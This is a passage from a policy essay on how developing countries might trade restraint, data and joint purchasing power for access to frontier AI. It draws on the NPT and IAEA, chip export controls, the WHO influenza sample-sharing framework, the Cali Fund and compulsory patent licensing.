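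The duty to accept inspection is much more precise than the duty to share technology. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* gave the first non-nuclear members 180 days to start negotiating an inspection agreement and another 18 months to bring it into force, so anyone could tell when a country was late. Article IV sets no deadline or amount for sharing and does not list what a supplier must share. Nobody could therefore show that France, for example, had shared too little reactor technology.

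### Help that depended on donors

The IAEA pays for inspections mainly from its regular budget, which every member must fund. Most of its help to developing countries comes from a Technical Cooperation Fund, to which contributions are voluntary. The target for 2024 was €96 million. Of the agency's 177 members, 111 paid their full share, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA. Many of the 50 were probably poor countries with small shares, so the fraction of the money missing was smaller than the fraction of members that didn't pay in full. The target for 2025 rose only to €98 million, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024).

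Voluntary funding is also less reliable. In the IAEA's accounts for 2024, revenue from compulsory contributions rose by 2% to €423.3 million, while voluntary cash contributions fell by 11.4%.

The programme helps roughly 150 countries and territories, so €96 million comes to about €640,000 each. That can do a lot of good. In the 1990s, with the agency's help, Zanzibar rid its main island of the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilised with radiation. But a power reactor costs billions. Developing countries also have to keep asking for help, because Article IV gives them no claim to any particular project. In a statement to the agency's board in June 2026, the G77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, encouraged the secretariat and other members to give them more opportunities to take part in research on fusion energy.

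### The suppliers' club and India's exemption

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Seven supplier states then began meeting privately in London to agree on common export rules, which they published in 1978.

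The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member countries. They promised restraint in selling equipment to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, since either process can produce material for a bomb. In 1992 they also agreed to make major nuclear sales only to buyers that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material.

The suppliers had a good argument for this, because India had shown that a peaceful reactor could be used to help make a bomb. Article IV also makes the right to peaceful technology conditional on the promise not to build weapons. But the suppliers had reduced the value of Article IV without amending the treaty, and most of the countries affected had no vote.

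On 6 September 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition, although India had caused the tightening of the rules and still had not joined the treaty. In return, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. It kept its nuclear weapons and has since bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner in Asia and hoped for reactor orders, neither of which a small country could offer, even if it had kept all its commitments since 1970.

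The United States has built the beginnings of a similar system for AI, largely on its own. It restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and later extended the controls to other countries. A framework of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration withdrew it that May but, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out, kept the legal authority behind it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a new system that would again sort countries into tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland. India and Israel never joined the NPT. As in 2008, a country's influence and diplomatic ties may affect its access more than its commitments do.

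### A fuel reserve that nobody is known to have used

A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad can lose its supply in a political dispute. That risk gives it a reason to enrich its own uranium, and the same machines can make material for a bomb. In December 2010 the IAEA's board approved a fuel bank to give countries less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The bank, in the Kazakh city of Öskemen, holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large reactor. The uranium arrived in late 2019. Donors gave $150 million to buy the fuel and run the bank for 20 years. A third of the money came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett.

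No country is known to have drawn on the fuel bank. A buyer must have lost its normal supply for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial, must have no unresolved problem with the inspectors, and must pay the market price. These rules exclude countries in dispute with the inspectors, which are among the most likely to lose their suppliers. The lack of use may also mean that the ordinary market works well, in which case the bank is cheap insurance. Its stock would not last long if several countries lost their fuel supply at once.

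Some developing countries distrusted the idea, and Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained when the board voted. A common worry was that guaranteed fuel would become an argument against countries enriching their own uranium, so the board did not require users to give up the right to do so.

CNAS, a think tank in Washington, has recommended a similar substitution for AI, in which the US government would support access to useful AI applications partly "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute" (CNAS 2025). A government that receives such an offer should understand that the US is offering access so that it won't build its own frontier compute, and should ask for more than a few free subscriptions. It could ask for a reserve modelled on the fuel bank.

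### Whether peaceful help spread the bomb

Suppliers that want to limit access to AI can cite research on the nuclear case. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) covers more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

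Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) ran a similar test on the IAEA's own programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*. They separated projects by subject and found that countries receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

Neither study settles whether the help caused the weapons programmes, because a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases also strongly influence the statistics. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or obtain weapons. The programmes gave them more technical ability, but also brought more scrutiny and gave them more to lose from sanctions.

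Brown and Kaplow's focus on the kind of help a country receives seems the most useful part of the nuclear evidence for AI. Large computing clusters and copies of model weights resemble fuel-cycle technology because the recipient can use them for other purposes. A clinic in Lilongwe that uses a monitored model hosted on a foreign company's computers is more like a hospital with a radiotherapy machine. The evidence is therefore a fair reason for caution about sharing weights, but a poor reason to refuse hosted access.

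### Trager's plan: certify countries and shut out the rest

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests that states could make access to AI technology or computing power conditional on joining an international governance body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) develops a version of this idea that relies mostly on trade.

Under one proposal, an International AI Organization would certify countries, while national regulators dealt with the companies. To be certified, a country would need laws that met minimum safety standards and officials able to enforce them. The standards might require it to license models trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Certified countries would refuse to import products made using AI from uncertified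 countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's safety oversight falls short of international standards, the American regulator can ban its airlines from the United States.

The organization could also require members to write these trade bans into their own law. Punishment for violations would then be automatic unless members acted to prevent it, whereas most treaties depend on someone finding the political will to punish. Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties work better when trade or finance measures back them up, but they acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if one very large market left.

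Joining would cost developing countries little, because the organization could monitor companies for governments that lack specialists. Trager and colleagues also want the organization or a separate body to share safe AI technology and widen access, but they don't devote a chapter to how this would work. They are wary of giving international inspectors direct access to developers, because states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets.

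A poor country should consider the penalty for failing certification. One of the models for this plan is the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes a "grey list" of those with weak ones. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold (2021) estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. If AI certification worked the same way, a government that intended to comply but had too few inspectors could lose a lot of foreign capital.

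### Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gives developing countries a larger part. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and stop outsiders from undercutting them, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing. Sharing the benefits would compensate countries for the burden of the other two commitments. Countries could choose among subsidised access to models, help adapting them, reserved capacity to run them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members draft these commitments, and acknowledges that some people in developing countries feel the IAEA's programmes have fallen short.

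The agreement has to prevent a country from taking the benefits and then leaving. If Ethiopia received chips and weights and quit the next year, it would still have them. This is a reason to prefer hosted access, which can be withdrawn. O'Keefe would cut expelled countries off from hardware and software. O'Keefe also suggests procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful members when they coordinate export controls. Lutnick's letter of June 2026 gives developing countries good reason to ask for the same protection.

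*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) follows the nuclear model most closely. An international agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access, as the IAEA does. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. This might be easier to enforce than nuclear export rules, because one to three companies control many steps in making AI chips, whereas each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield concedes that critics may call the agreement unfair because, like the NPT, it would divide countries into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not.

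The plan also includes a frontier model that the United States and its allies would build together with companies, and Belfield describes two ways to distribute it:

- **One central service.** Users in every participating country would reach the model through an API run by the joint project. This makes theft and misuse less likely, but whoever runs the service can end it.
- **Licensed national operators.** The project would send the weights to an approved company or public agency in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it locally. The international agency would watch for forbidden copying and dangerous changes.

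Belfield compares the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. A power station has to keep buying fuel because its reactor uses it up, but running a model does not use up its weights, so a national operator needs its supplier only for newer models. That would give the country more security than imported fuel does, but it would also make suppliers more reluctant to agree.

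The participants Belfield lists are rich democracies such as Britain, Japan and Canada, with the United States as the main decision-maker. A developing country would first have to persuade them to widen the membership.

### How little the draft treaties offer

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the suggested thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for countries to join.

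Scholefield and colleagues then recommend a conditional treaty of their own, under which work on a model above the threshold could continue only while public AI safety institutes judged its risks acceptable. Their recommendations cover audits, reporting by cloud companies and inspections in some detail, but none gives a country access to anything.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) covers access in a single sentence, under which members would "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI globally. Good faith was also the standard that the NPT set for disarmament. By contrast, the draft has detailed rules on thresholds, hardware reporting and yearly review conferences.

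Researchers whose main concern is catastrophe wrote these drafts, so they spent more effort on preventing it. A Bangladeshi negotiator who accepted such a draft as the starting text would have to add everything of immediate use to the country.

### Selling a promise that costs nothing

Malawi cannot build a frontier model. If it promises not to build one without inspection, Washington seems to gain nothing worth paying for.

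The nuclear record largely supports this objection. Countries that could have built a bomb got more for their restraint than countries that could not, though they did not always get everything they were promised. West Germany and Japan ratified the NPT only in 1975 and 1976, after bargaining over how intrusive the inspections would be, and both went on to enrich uranium. North Korea had a reactor that produced plutonium, and in 1994 the United States promised it two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in return for freezing it. The deal collapsed after Washington accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and the promised reactors were never finished.

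However, a promise can be cheap to make and still be worth something to the supplier. In the earlier Nash example, a coalition with a fallback of 7 ended with 8. Suppose it adds a safety promise that is worth v to the supplier and costs the coalition c to keep. The product of the two gains becomes (3 − p − c)(p − 1 + v), where p is what the coalition gives besides the promise. Making this as large as possible leads to:

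coalition ends with = 8 + (v − c) ÷ 2

Malawi loses nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, but the promise's value to the supplier, v, is also close to zero, so the coalition still ends with 8. If Malaysia's promise to open its data centres to inspection were worth 1.2 to the supplier and reduced Malaysia's own payoff by 0.2, a coalition that included Malaysia would end with 8.5. The gain from promising restraint therefore depends on what a country could do if it refused.

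### How many chips a haven would need

It could, for one thing, host data centres that ignore other countries' safety rules. Belfield calls such a place a compute haven, by analogy with a tax haven. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, which gives a rough idea of how large a haven would have to be:

time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

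| Training run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations (Trager's licensing threshold) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ (OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023) | 19 months | 58 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ (reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order) | 8 years | 9 to 10 months | 29 days |

At about $30,000 each, 1,000 chips cost $30 million, which many middle-income countries could afford. With them, a country could break the 2023 licensing rule within a month. But the resulting model would be well below GPT-4, which is itself long out of date, so few suppliers would offer much to prevent it. A haven for frontier developers would need roughly the $3 billion of chips in the last column, plus buildings and power stations. American companies design most of the best chips, and Washington can refuse to license their sale. Belfield notes that chips are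 also hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. A haven that obtained one shipment would need another within a few years.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A criminal group can run a strong open-weight model on one well-equipped server, and no export authority is likely to notice. Supplier states therefore have a practical interest in police who will find and seize that server. Almost any country can offer such policing. A promise from a whole region is worth more than a single country's, which is worth little because the group can move across the border.

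### Sheltering developers and refusing inspection

A country could also take in a developer that wanted to escape regulation at home. Such a developer would have little to escape for now, since the United States does not require a licence to train a frontier model. A company that moved to Mombasa to avoid American rules might also lose its supply of American chips.

Refusing inspection is a more serious possibility in countries where many American chips are already running or in transit. The Carnegie Endowment warned that looser controls would let large-scale smuggling to China continue, and customs officers in third countries are well placed to stop it. In July 2025, while Washington was reportedly considering limits on chip sales to Malaysia, the country began to require permits for the export and trans-shipment of American AI chips. This was useful to Washington, but Malaysia acted mainly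 to protect its own supply of chips and received no promise about models.

New technology may weaken this kind of leverage. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, all of which the United States could introduce in about a year. One way to check location, which Belfield also describes, is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which will arrive too late if the chip has moved too far away. A supplier with such tools would depend less on local inspectors, though it would still need somebody with legal authority to enter a building.

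Restraint currently gives most developing countries little leverage. It gives moderate leverage to a few, such as Malaysia and India, that have large data centres or sit on smuggling routes. Offering restraint works better than threatening to abandon it, because a government that announced it would become a haven would probably lose its chips and hosted access long before it attracted a frontier developer.

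### What would make restraint more valuable

The most important change would be strict limits in the supplier states. If the 2026 calls for a global framework on AI risk led Washington and Beijing to cap the size of training runs, each would worry that developers would move abroad, or that the other side would secretly train a model in a third country. Both would then need to be able to inspect every state with 10,000 good chips. The NPT's sponsors wanted nearly universal membership for a similar reason.

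Restraint would also be worth more if developers needed fewer chips, or if China sold good ones without conditions. Belfield admits that better algorithms, or methods for spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for controlling AI through chips. Hardware controls would then catch fewer dangerous projects, and suppliers would have to rely more on the governments of the countries where those projects were based.

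The opportunity to trade restraint for access may not last. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer allies monitored access to frontier models if they acted at home to stop the spread of AI weapons. It also warns that a country far enough ahead in AI might one day be able to break almost any promise with few consequences. Developing countries should therefore prefer benefits they receive early and can keep, such as training and repaired software, to a share of something that may exist in ten years.

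Trager, O'Keefe and Belfield all propose shutting non-members out of some trade or technology, which would lower the value of staying outside. In the earlier example, a coalition whose fallback drops from 7 to 4 ends with 6.5 instead of 8. Even if its safety promise added 0.5, as in the Malaysian case, it would end with 7, still less than it would have had without the regime. A coalition that can help design such a regime should therefore get the amount of access and the deadline for providing it into the text before it accepts any penalty for outsiders.

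## Trading data for access: genetic resources and virus samples

Some countries that could never use a frontier model to threaten others still hold material that foreign companies want and cannot easily make, such as a plant that grows nowhere else, a new virus strain or recordings of a language. Since 1992, developing countries have tried to provide such material only in return for a share of the benefits. AI developers also build products from other people's material, so these attempts give some idea of what a government could get for its data.

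### Plants and the Nagoya Protocol

The Convention on Biological Diversity, signed in 1992, recognises each state's authority over the genetic resources (plants, animals and microbes with potentially useful genes) on its territory. A company that wants a sample needs the state's consent and a contract on sharing the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, added enforcement abroad by requiring members to check that their own companies and researchers obtained foreign samples legally. More than 140 parties have joined the protocol, but the United States belongs to neither treaty.

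The returns have mostly been small. In 1991 the American drug company Merck agreed to pay INBio, a research institute in Costa Rica, about $1 million plus royalties for samples from the country's forests. Supporters of the convention cited the deal as a model, but no drug reached the market, and INBio later ran into financial trouble. Ethiopia did worse with teff, the grain it uses for flatbread. In 2005 it gave a Dutch company access to teff varieties in return for royalties and licence fees. The company went bankrupt in 2009 after paying about €4,000, and its patent on teff flour passed to another firm, which had the same directors but was not bound by the contract with Ethiopia.

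South Africa has done better with rooibos tea. Under a 2019 agreement, the industry pays the Khoi and San peoples, who first knew the plant's uses, 1.5% of the price farmers receive. The first payment, in 2022, was about $700,000. Rooibos grows commercially in only one region of South Africa, and tea companies need a new harvest every year, whereas a drug company may need a forest sample only once.

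The protocol covers physical samples, but scientists publish genetic sequences in free online databases, and a company can often work from the sequence without importing the plant.

### How Indonesia stopped sending flu samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. For decades, national laboratories sent them free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). A few laboratories in the network, mostly in rich countries, chose vaccine strains and passed them to companies. The companies sold the vaccines at prices that many of the countries supplying the samples could not afford.

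The H5N1 bird flu made this arrangement hard to defend. By the end of 2006 the virus had killed 58 people in Indonesia, more than in any other country. Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without asking Indonesia. At the start of 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples to the network, and in February it signed a preliminary agreement to give the American company Baxter samples in return for help making vaccines.

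The refusal worked because WHO could not easily replace the samples. Vietnam and Egypt also had H5N1, but their strains differed from Indonesia's. Without Indonesian samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus there was becoming more contagious or whether existing vaccines would work against it. Withholding the samples also put Indonesians at risk, since they would probably have been the first victims of a new pandemic strain. Critics, including the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke, accused the country of endangering the world.

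After a WHO meeting in Jakarta in March 2007, Supari promised to resume sharing virus samples, but Indonesia sent only a few over the next year or so. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, called for new rules, and the talks took four years. The 2009 swine flu pandemic strengthened developing countries' case, because rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine through advance contracts. The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

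### Contracts, vaccine shares and yearly payments

The framework has two standard contracts. One covers laboratories inside the WHO network. The other covers companies and institutes outside it, which have to sign before they receive flu viruses with pandemic potential. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must accept at least two of six commitments:

- donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it is produced;
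- reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate antiviral drugs;
- reserve antiviral drugs at affordable prices;
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms;
- license it to them without royalties.

WHO can negotiate the percentages between 5% and 20%. The words "as it is produced" prevent a company from delaying WHO's share. At 10%, if a factory makes 10 million doses a week, WHO receives a million that week. If the company had promised 10% of the year's output instead, it could serve its richest customers first and send WHO its share in December.

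Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million or so a year, half of its running costs. Because payment is based on use of the network, WHO does not have to prove which sample led to which vaccine. Most of the money goes to laboratories and disease surveillance, mainly in developing countries. These payments are more dependable than the donations that fund the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical help.

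WHO has estimated that the contracts would give it around 400 million doses in a pandemic. No flu pandemic has occurred since 2009, so the contracts are untested. Governments are not parties to the companies' contracts, so they could stop factories on their territory from exporting doses, as several did with COVID-19 vaccines. The framework also applies only to flu viruses with pandemic potential, and its contracts cover virus samples rather than genetic sequences.

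Indonesia bore most of the diplomatic burden of this bargain but shares the benefits with every other developing country. A country considering withholding its data to benefit a coalition should therefore ask the other members for support before it starts.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement applies the same exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests as they produced them. They would donate at least 10% of production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The 20% would be double the usual share under the flu framework, but more than four-fifths of the world's people live outside high-income countries.

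None of this has taken effect. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and 60 must then ratify it. The annex was due in May 2026, but on 22 May the Assembly gave negotiators another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). After the ninth round of talks ended in November, the aim was still to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

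Negotiators can choose between the African countries' federated model and a hybrid model proposed by the European Union (EU). Under the federated model, pathogen samples and data would stay with countries or regions. A manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with the country or regional body holding the data, and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. According to Buder, both models include a network of laboratories, recognised sequence databases and binding contracts. They differ on where the data would be kept, on what terms laboratories could share them, and when a company would begin to owe something in return.

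The dispute about contracts is partly about who drafts them and when. In December 2025 more than 80 states submitted full standard contracts, which many want to include in the annex. The alternative is for the annex to set minimum terms and for WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer later. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts and that its chief negotiator has called the demand for them "transactional". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there was nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side had committed to. That reply is fair, because a country that must share a virus within days has no time to negotiate terms first and has little left to bargain with afterwards.

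Even the scope of the system is unsettled. In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover and whether to leave out influenza, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Several delegations saw no reason to rush.

Love (2026), of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, doubts in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that control over samples gives developing countries reliable leverage. Several countries usually have the same pathogen, so a company can get it elsewhere, and it is hard to prove whose sample or sequence a company used. Love also argues that restrictions on data slow the scientists who develop vaccines, and that governments should instead impose the duty to share when a company asks them to approve or buy its product.

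Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Pakistan answered part of this objection in November. Pakistan argued that finding a sequence somewhere is different from getting it quickly, lawfully and with a clear record of its origin. Companies value speed and legal certainty, so a good system could charge something for them, though probably less than for a virus available nowhere else. Love's alternative also has a weakness, because the United States and the EU can impose conditions on a vaccine maker that wants to sell there, but Chad would mainly hurt its own patients by refusing to approve a vaccine.

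Separate deals could weaken the developing countries' position further. The United States left WHO in January 2026 and has been offering health aid directly to African governments while asking them for health data and disease samples. Kenya signed an agreement in December 2025 for up to $1.6 billion in US funding, and its High Court suspended the data-sharing part a week later. In February 2026 Zimbabwe turned down $367 million over five years, objecting that the proposal did not guarantee it access to any resulting medicines. Governments with patients to treat will find such offers hard to refuse, but each one that accepts gives the United States another source of samples.

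### The Cali Fund's first $1,000

Members of the biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund to close the gap for genetic sequences. Under a 2024 decision made in Colombia, large companies that profit from sequence data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. According to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026), a company counts as large if its three-year averages exceed two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. At least half of the fund's money should support the priorities of Indigenous peoples and local communities.

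The word "should" makes the payments voluntary. Carbon Brief's *Revealed Cali Fund for nature still empty as emails show industry hesitation* notes that many African and Latin American countries had wanted a binding system. When the Cali Fund opened in February 2025, UNDP's *The Cali Fund launches in the margins of the resumed session* (2025) described companies as "expected" to contribute. IPS News reported hopes that the fund would raise about $1 billion a year.

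The fund received its first payment that November, $1,000 from TierraViva AI, a British start-up that uses AI and public sequence databases to support conservation. This was a millionth of the hoped-for annual income. TierraViva AI (2025) noted in its letter to the convention's secretariat that it was too small to be asked to contribute. The American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had pledged money earlier but had not paid by December 2025, according to *‘Cali Fund’ aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation* (Chandrasekhar and Dwyer, 2025). Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that the fund was still "nearly empty" at the end of October 2026.

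Companies say they have held back partly because they don't know how the fund would spend the money or whether their competitors would pay too. But the simplest reason is that they lose nothing by refusing, since the databases stay open to everyone. Under the flu framework, by contrast, a company has to sign an agreement before WHO's network sends it a virus.

At the October 2026 conference in Armenia, Egypt, speaking for the African countries, argued that companies should not decide alone whether to contribute to the fund, according to an automatic transcript cited by EconoTimes. Russia wanted payments to stay voluntary. At their next conference, in Ecuador in 2028, governments will review how well the fund works.

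An AI developer with $20 billion in revenue would pay $20 million at the suggested rate of 0.1% of revenue, but if it made a loss, it would pay nothing at the other suggested rate, 1% of profits. Developing countries that ask AI companies for a yearly payment should therefore base it on revenue.

### What developers have already copied

Public text is more like genetic sequences than flu samples. The American charity Common Crawl has copied web pages and given the copies away for more than 15 years, and many developers have trained models on them. A newspaper in Nairobi can try to block the programs that collect its new articles, but it cannot get back those already copied.

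Developers can also find substitutes. If Kenya withholds Swahili text, they can use text from Tanzania or machine-translate English text. A country would struggle to prove that a developer had used its material, because developers rarely publish a full list of their training data. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of that data, which may help a little.

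Some owners of text have been paid well. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Both sellers had a steady supply of new material and the means to sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle a claim that it had downloaded pirated books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors' leverage came from the piracy. The settlement covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so it must have excluded most books published in Africa.

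A government with a large market can ask for payment without tracing which data a company used. In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's government proposed to let AI developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained. In return, developers would pay a central body royalties set as a share of the revenue from their AI systems. India would collect from companies because they sell there, which is the same logic as Love's advice on vaccines. A small country could hardly enforce such a scheme alone.

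### Which data still give bargaining power

Countries have more power over data that developers have not copied and will need again. The ratings in this table are estimates.

| Data | Could a developer find a substitute? | Does the country control new supply? | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Usually has a copy already | Barely | Very low |
| Satellite images | Yes, from foreign satellites | No | Very low |
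| Speech in languages with little online material | Yes, by paying for new recordings | Partly | Low to moderate |
| Unpublished tests of local knowledge | Yes, but customers may trust its own tests less | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Crop, soil and land surveys | Only through fieldwork | Yes | Moderate |
| Linked health records | For common diseases, yes; for local ones, often not | Yes | Moderate, perhaps high for a large country |

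Developers need recorded speech to build models that work by voice, which is important where many people cannot read. But a developer will not pay more for recordings than it would cost to make its own. African Next Voices, a project supported by the Gates Foundation, recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages with a grant of $2.2 million, or roughly $244 an hour. At that rate, a developer could replace a national collection of 10,000 hours for $2.4 million. That is about 3% of the $80 million estimated earlier for giving a million public employees the best model for a year. A government could therefore trade language data for a useful discount, but not for a guarantee of supply.

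African researchers have written licences meant to earn something from such recordings. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, developed at universities in South Africa and Kenya, gives users in Africa and other developing countries generous terms and requires others to share benefits. Under the Esethu licence, first used for a small collection of recordings in the South African language isiXhosa, outside companies pay a charge that funds new recordings. Both licences give local start-ups cheap data that Google could otherwise take just as easily as they could. But to enforce the terms, the owners would have to discover a breach and pay for a lawsuit, and no large payment under either licence has become public.

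Satellite data are a relatively weak bargaining asset because the United States and the EU give away images of the whole planet from their own satellites. In 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted a principle that a photographed state should have access to the images of its territory without discrimination and at reasonable cost. The principle is not binding, but it is a useful model for an access clause. A country does control knowledge of what the images show. For example, a developer that wants to predict maize harvests in Zambia needs to know what farmers harvested in each field, and the agriculture ministry can collect that information every year.

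Health records are probably the most valuable of the six, particularly where hospitals have followed patients for years. American records reveal little about how malaria or drug-resistant tuberculosis progresses in Mozambique. Health records are also the most dangerous to trade. Even without names, a combination of age, village and illness may identify a patient, and a clinic that loses its patients' trust will collect worse data. A government could borrow from the African federated approach and keep the records on its own computers, letting an approved developer train or test a model there. The developer might then bring only a smaller model, for fear that someone would steal the weights.

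### A standard contract for data

A country that hands over data cannot take back what a model has learned from them, whereas a developer can end hosted access within hours. The order of delivery therefore matters as much as the price. A standard contract based on the flu framework, with corrections for the failures of teff and the Cali Fund, could contain these terms:

1. The developer may use the data only for stated purposes and may not pass them on. Any company that buys the developer or takes over the resulting model accepts the same duties.
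2. The developer chooses at least two returns from a fixed list, each with a minimum amount. The list could include free use, reserved running capacity, the right to adapt a hosted model, and an open-weight model that works well in the language concerned.
3. If the developer releases a new model only to selected organisations, it reserves a tenth of the places for organisations that the data suppliers choose, and admits them at the same time as the others.
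4. The developer makes a yearly payment based on its revenue, whether or not anyone can show which data improved which model.
5. The country delivers the data in instalments, each after the developer has provided the access due for the previous one.
6. If access stops for any reason, including a government order, so does the delivery of data, and the developer pays a sum fixed in advance.

The third term adapts the vaccine makers' promise to share doses as they produce them. Project Glasswing had about 200 partner organisations after its expansion in June 2026, so a tenth of the places would have been about 20. The coalition could have given them to hospitals, banks and electricity companies in countries left out under Anthropic's selection rule.

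A frontier developer would readily agree to free use in exchange for good speech data, because running a model costs it less than it charges. It would probably accept the third and fourth terms only from a large group offering health or farm data it could not get elsewhere. US reciprocal trade agreements should not prevent such a voluntary contract.

One body should sign data agreements on behalf of many countries, as WHO does for flu virus samples, so that a developer seeking Swahili recordings cannot get better terms by making Kenya and Tanzania compete.

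## Using patent law and joint purchasing: medicines and vaccines

Countries with nothing scarce to trade can still override a patent or combine their orders. Developing countries did both to make HIV treatment affordable. Around 2000, the patented drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year. By 2023, the Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poorer countries, could buy a better combination for less than $45. The governments that benefited had little that drug companies wanted, so a small country seeking access to a frontier model has good reason to study these methods.

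### What a government may do with a patent

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for at least 20 years after applying. In return, the inventor must publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. The WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect in 1995. It requires members to grant patents in all fields of technology, including medicine, though developing countries had up to ten years to comply fully.

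A compulsory licence is a government's permission to use an invention without the patent owner's consent. Article 31 of the WTO agreement allows one on these main conditions:

- Whoever wants to use the invention must first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable terms. A government can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use.
- The owner receives adequate payment and can ask a court or another independent body to review the decision.
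- The licence covers only its stated purpose and leaves the owner free to license others.
- The product must go mainly to the domestic market.

Governments that tried to use such powers met strong resistance. About 40 drug companies sued South Africa over a law meant to bring in cheaper medicines, and the United States brought a WTO case against Brazil's patent law. The South Centre's *Doha Declaration on TRIPS and Health* (2013) traces the WTO's talks on medicines to these disputes. In April 2001 the African Group of WTO members obtained a special session on the subject. That October, after letters containing anthrax killed several Americans, the US government threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic, which made it harder for it to criticize other countries for similar measures.

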